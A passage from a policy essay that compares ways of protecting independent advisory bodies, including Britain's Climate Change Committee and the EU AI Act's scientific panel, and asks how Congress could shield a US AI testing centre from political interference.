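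Long terms can fail to protect a body's members even when the body itself survives. Congress gave members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, six-year terms, with a third of the seats opening every two years. A new president who waited for terms to expire would not have chosen most of the board until the fourth year in office. In April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed all 22 serving members at once, one of them told CBS News (*Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*). Long terms protect members well from a government that is merely impatient to replace them, but much less from one willing to dismiss them and defend the decision later.

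### The Climate Change Committee and the duty to respond

Britain's Climate Change Committee relies more on duties that the law places on ministers than on its members' terms of office. Parliament created it in the Climate Change Act 2008, which only a handful of MPs voted against. The act sets a long-term target for greenhouse gas emissions, which since 2019 has been net zero by 2050. It also requires the government to set a legal limit on emissions, called a "carbon budget", for every five-year period.

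The committee has a chair and five to eight other members, and it must advise on the level of each budget. Ministers must take this advice into account before they ask Parliament to approve a figure, normally about 12 years before the budget period starts. If they choose a different level from the one the committee recommended, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on the country's progress by the end of June each year, and the government must reply by 15 October. Ministers may direct how the committee works, but not what it advises.

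A government with a duty to respond can still reject the committee's advice, but it must answer by law, and refusing is embarrassing because opponents, journalists and courts can read its reasons. The committee also knows in advance when the decision will come, which a think tank often doesn't. The duty Congress placed on the Pentagon after the National Security Commission on AI was weaker, because it soon expired and nobody had to publish the answers.

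Between 2009 and 2021 British governments set six carbon budgets, all in line with the committee's advice, a record few advisory bodies can match. A Labour government set the first three, a coalition the fourth, and Conservative governments the fifth and sixth.

The record is weaker evidence of added influence than it looks, because the parties agreed about climate policy for most of those years. The committee may also have avoided figures it expected ministers to reject. The fourth budget is the best test. In 2011 the Treasury and the business department resisted the recommended level, while the energy secretary supported it. The prime minister, David Cameron, sided with the committee but promised a review, which left the figure unchanged in 2014. Without the committee's number, a legal deadline and the need to justify any other number in public, the opponents might well have won a looser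 budget.

The committee has had less success with the policies needed to meet the budgets. Emissions stayed within the first three, helped by the recession after 2008 and the decline of coal power. But in July 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts required to reach the country's 2030 target. Ministers must by law respond to the committee's proposals on home heating or farming, but they can just promise to consider the matter, much as the technology department did with Matt Clifford's proposals on data. Such policies are harder for a minister to adopt than a limit for a period 12 years away, because measures like replacing people's boilers are expensive and annoy voters straight away.

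Courts have partly made up for this. Campaign groups sued over the government's plans for meeting the budgets, and the High Court ruled the plans unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024. Each time, ministers had to write a new plan. But the judges were enforcing the government's own duties under the act, and no court can order a minister to accept the committee's advice on a particular policy.

Without repealing the act, a hostile government could underfund the committee, appoint weak members or leave posts empty. Even governments that supported the committee left it with only an interim chair for about two years after Lord Deben's term ended in 2023. A government with a majority could also repeal the act. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to do that if her party returned to power, although Conservative governments had set two of the budgets and the net zero target.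 Repeal would require a public debate and votes in both houses, whereas ministers could close the AI Security Institute with an announcement.

An AI version of the committee would also need something for ministers to set. A carbon budget is a single number that everyone can compare with the committee's advice, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Parliament might require ministers to decide every two years which model abilities should trigger government testing, after taking advice from an independent committee. A minister could still accept the advice and then fail to enforce the testing.

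### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to set up a scientific panel of outside experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The members must be independent of AI companies and may not seek or take instructions from anyone.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the act's conditions for "systemic risk". Developers of models that meet those conditions have stricter duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The act presumes that a model meets the conditions if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The panel can also alert the office to a model that took fewer calculations to train but may be just as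 capable.

An alert must identify the developer's contact point and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the company, test the model or formally classify it as a systemic risk. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain company information that panel members need for their work.

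The panel resembles a foresight body Stix imagined in 2021, which would be independent of the Commission, monitor the technology and propose additions to the list of high-risk AI systems. The panel has a formal route to the officials who decide, so unlike a think tank, it doesn't have to persuade anyone to read its advice.

But the act says only that the Commission "may" act at each step. The alert procedure doesn't oblige it to investigate, or to explain publicly why it hasn't. A British minister who departs from the Climate Change Committee's figure has to give Parliament reasons, while the AI Office has to tell only the AI Board, a group of national representatives, what measures it takes. The Commission also chooses the panel's members, for renewable two-year terms, so an expert who hopes to stay on depends on the institution that a strongly worded alert might embarrass.

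No alert from the panel seems to have become public. The panel has had little time to issue one, since the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The act also doesn't require alerts to be published, so the panel could have sent one without outsiders knowing. The power to issue alerts can also matter before it is used, if a company corrects a problem because it fears one. Until a case becomes public, outsiders can't tell whether the Commission would act on a warning it didn't want.

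The panel's existence is fairly secure, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the act to abolish it. But an unsympathetic Commission could still weaken the panel by appointing cautious experts, giving them little support and ignoring their alerts.

### Could Congress protect the testing centre?

On 25 June 2026, shortly after the White House had stopped the American centre's reports, the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Such a law would stop a president from simply closing the centre, the way Trump ended Biden's AI order, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately each year.

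The experience of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office suggests that a statute might protect much less than its drafters expect. The law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. In 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget. By August 2026 the office had moved all its public reports, including old ones, behind a login that requires a Defence Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together the military's weaknesses from the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand answers, but as members of the minority party they could not compel him to answer.

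The official's concern may be genuine, and it would also apply to AI testing. A full report on how a model can break into a bank's network is dangerous to publish. This gives any government a good reason for secrecy, which it can also use to hide inconvenient findings. Congress could make such misuse harder by requiring the centre to publish, within a fixed time, the name of every model it tested and a short statement of the result, and to send the details to the relevant committees in confidence. The Solarium Commission's losses in 2025 are a reason to specify minimum funding too.

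Protecting the director from dismissal would be harder. Congress could limit the grounds to misconduct or neglect, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar limit for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator with a single director. The court might treat a testing centre differently, since the centre wouldn't regulate anyone.

A well-protected centre could also end up like the National AI Advisory Committee, secure in law but ignored. To prevent that, Congress would have to impose a duty on those who receive the centre's findings. It could, for example, require the commerce secretary to respond publicly within 60 days when the centre reports a serious danger, and to give reasons if the government decides not to act. The secretary could still give bad reasons, but members of Congress would know about the warning.
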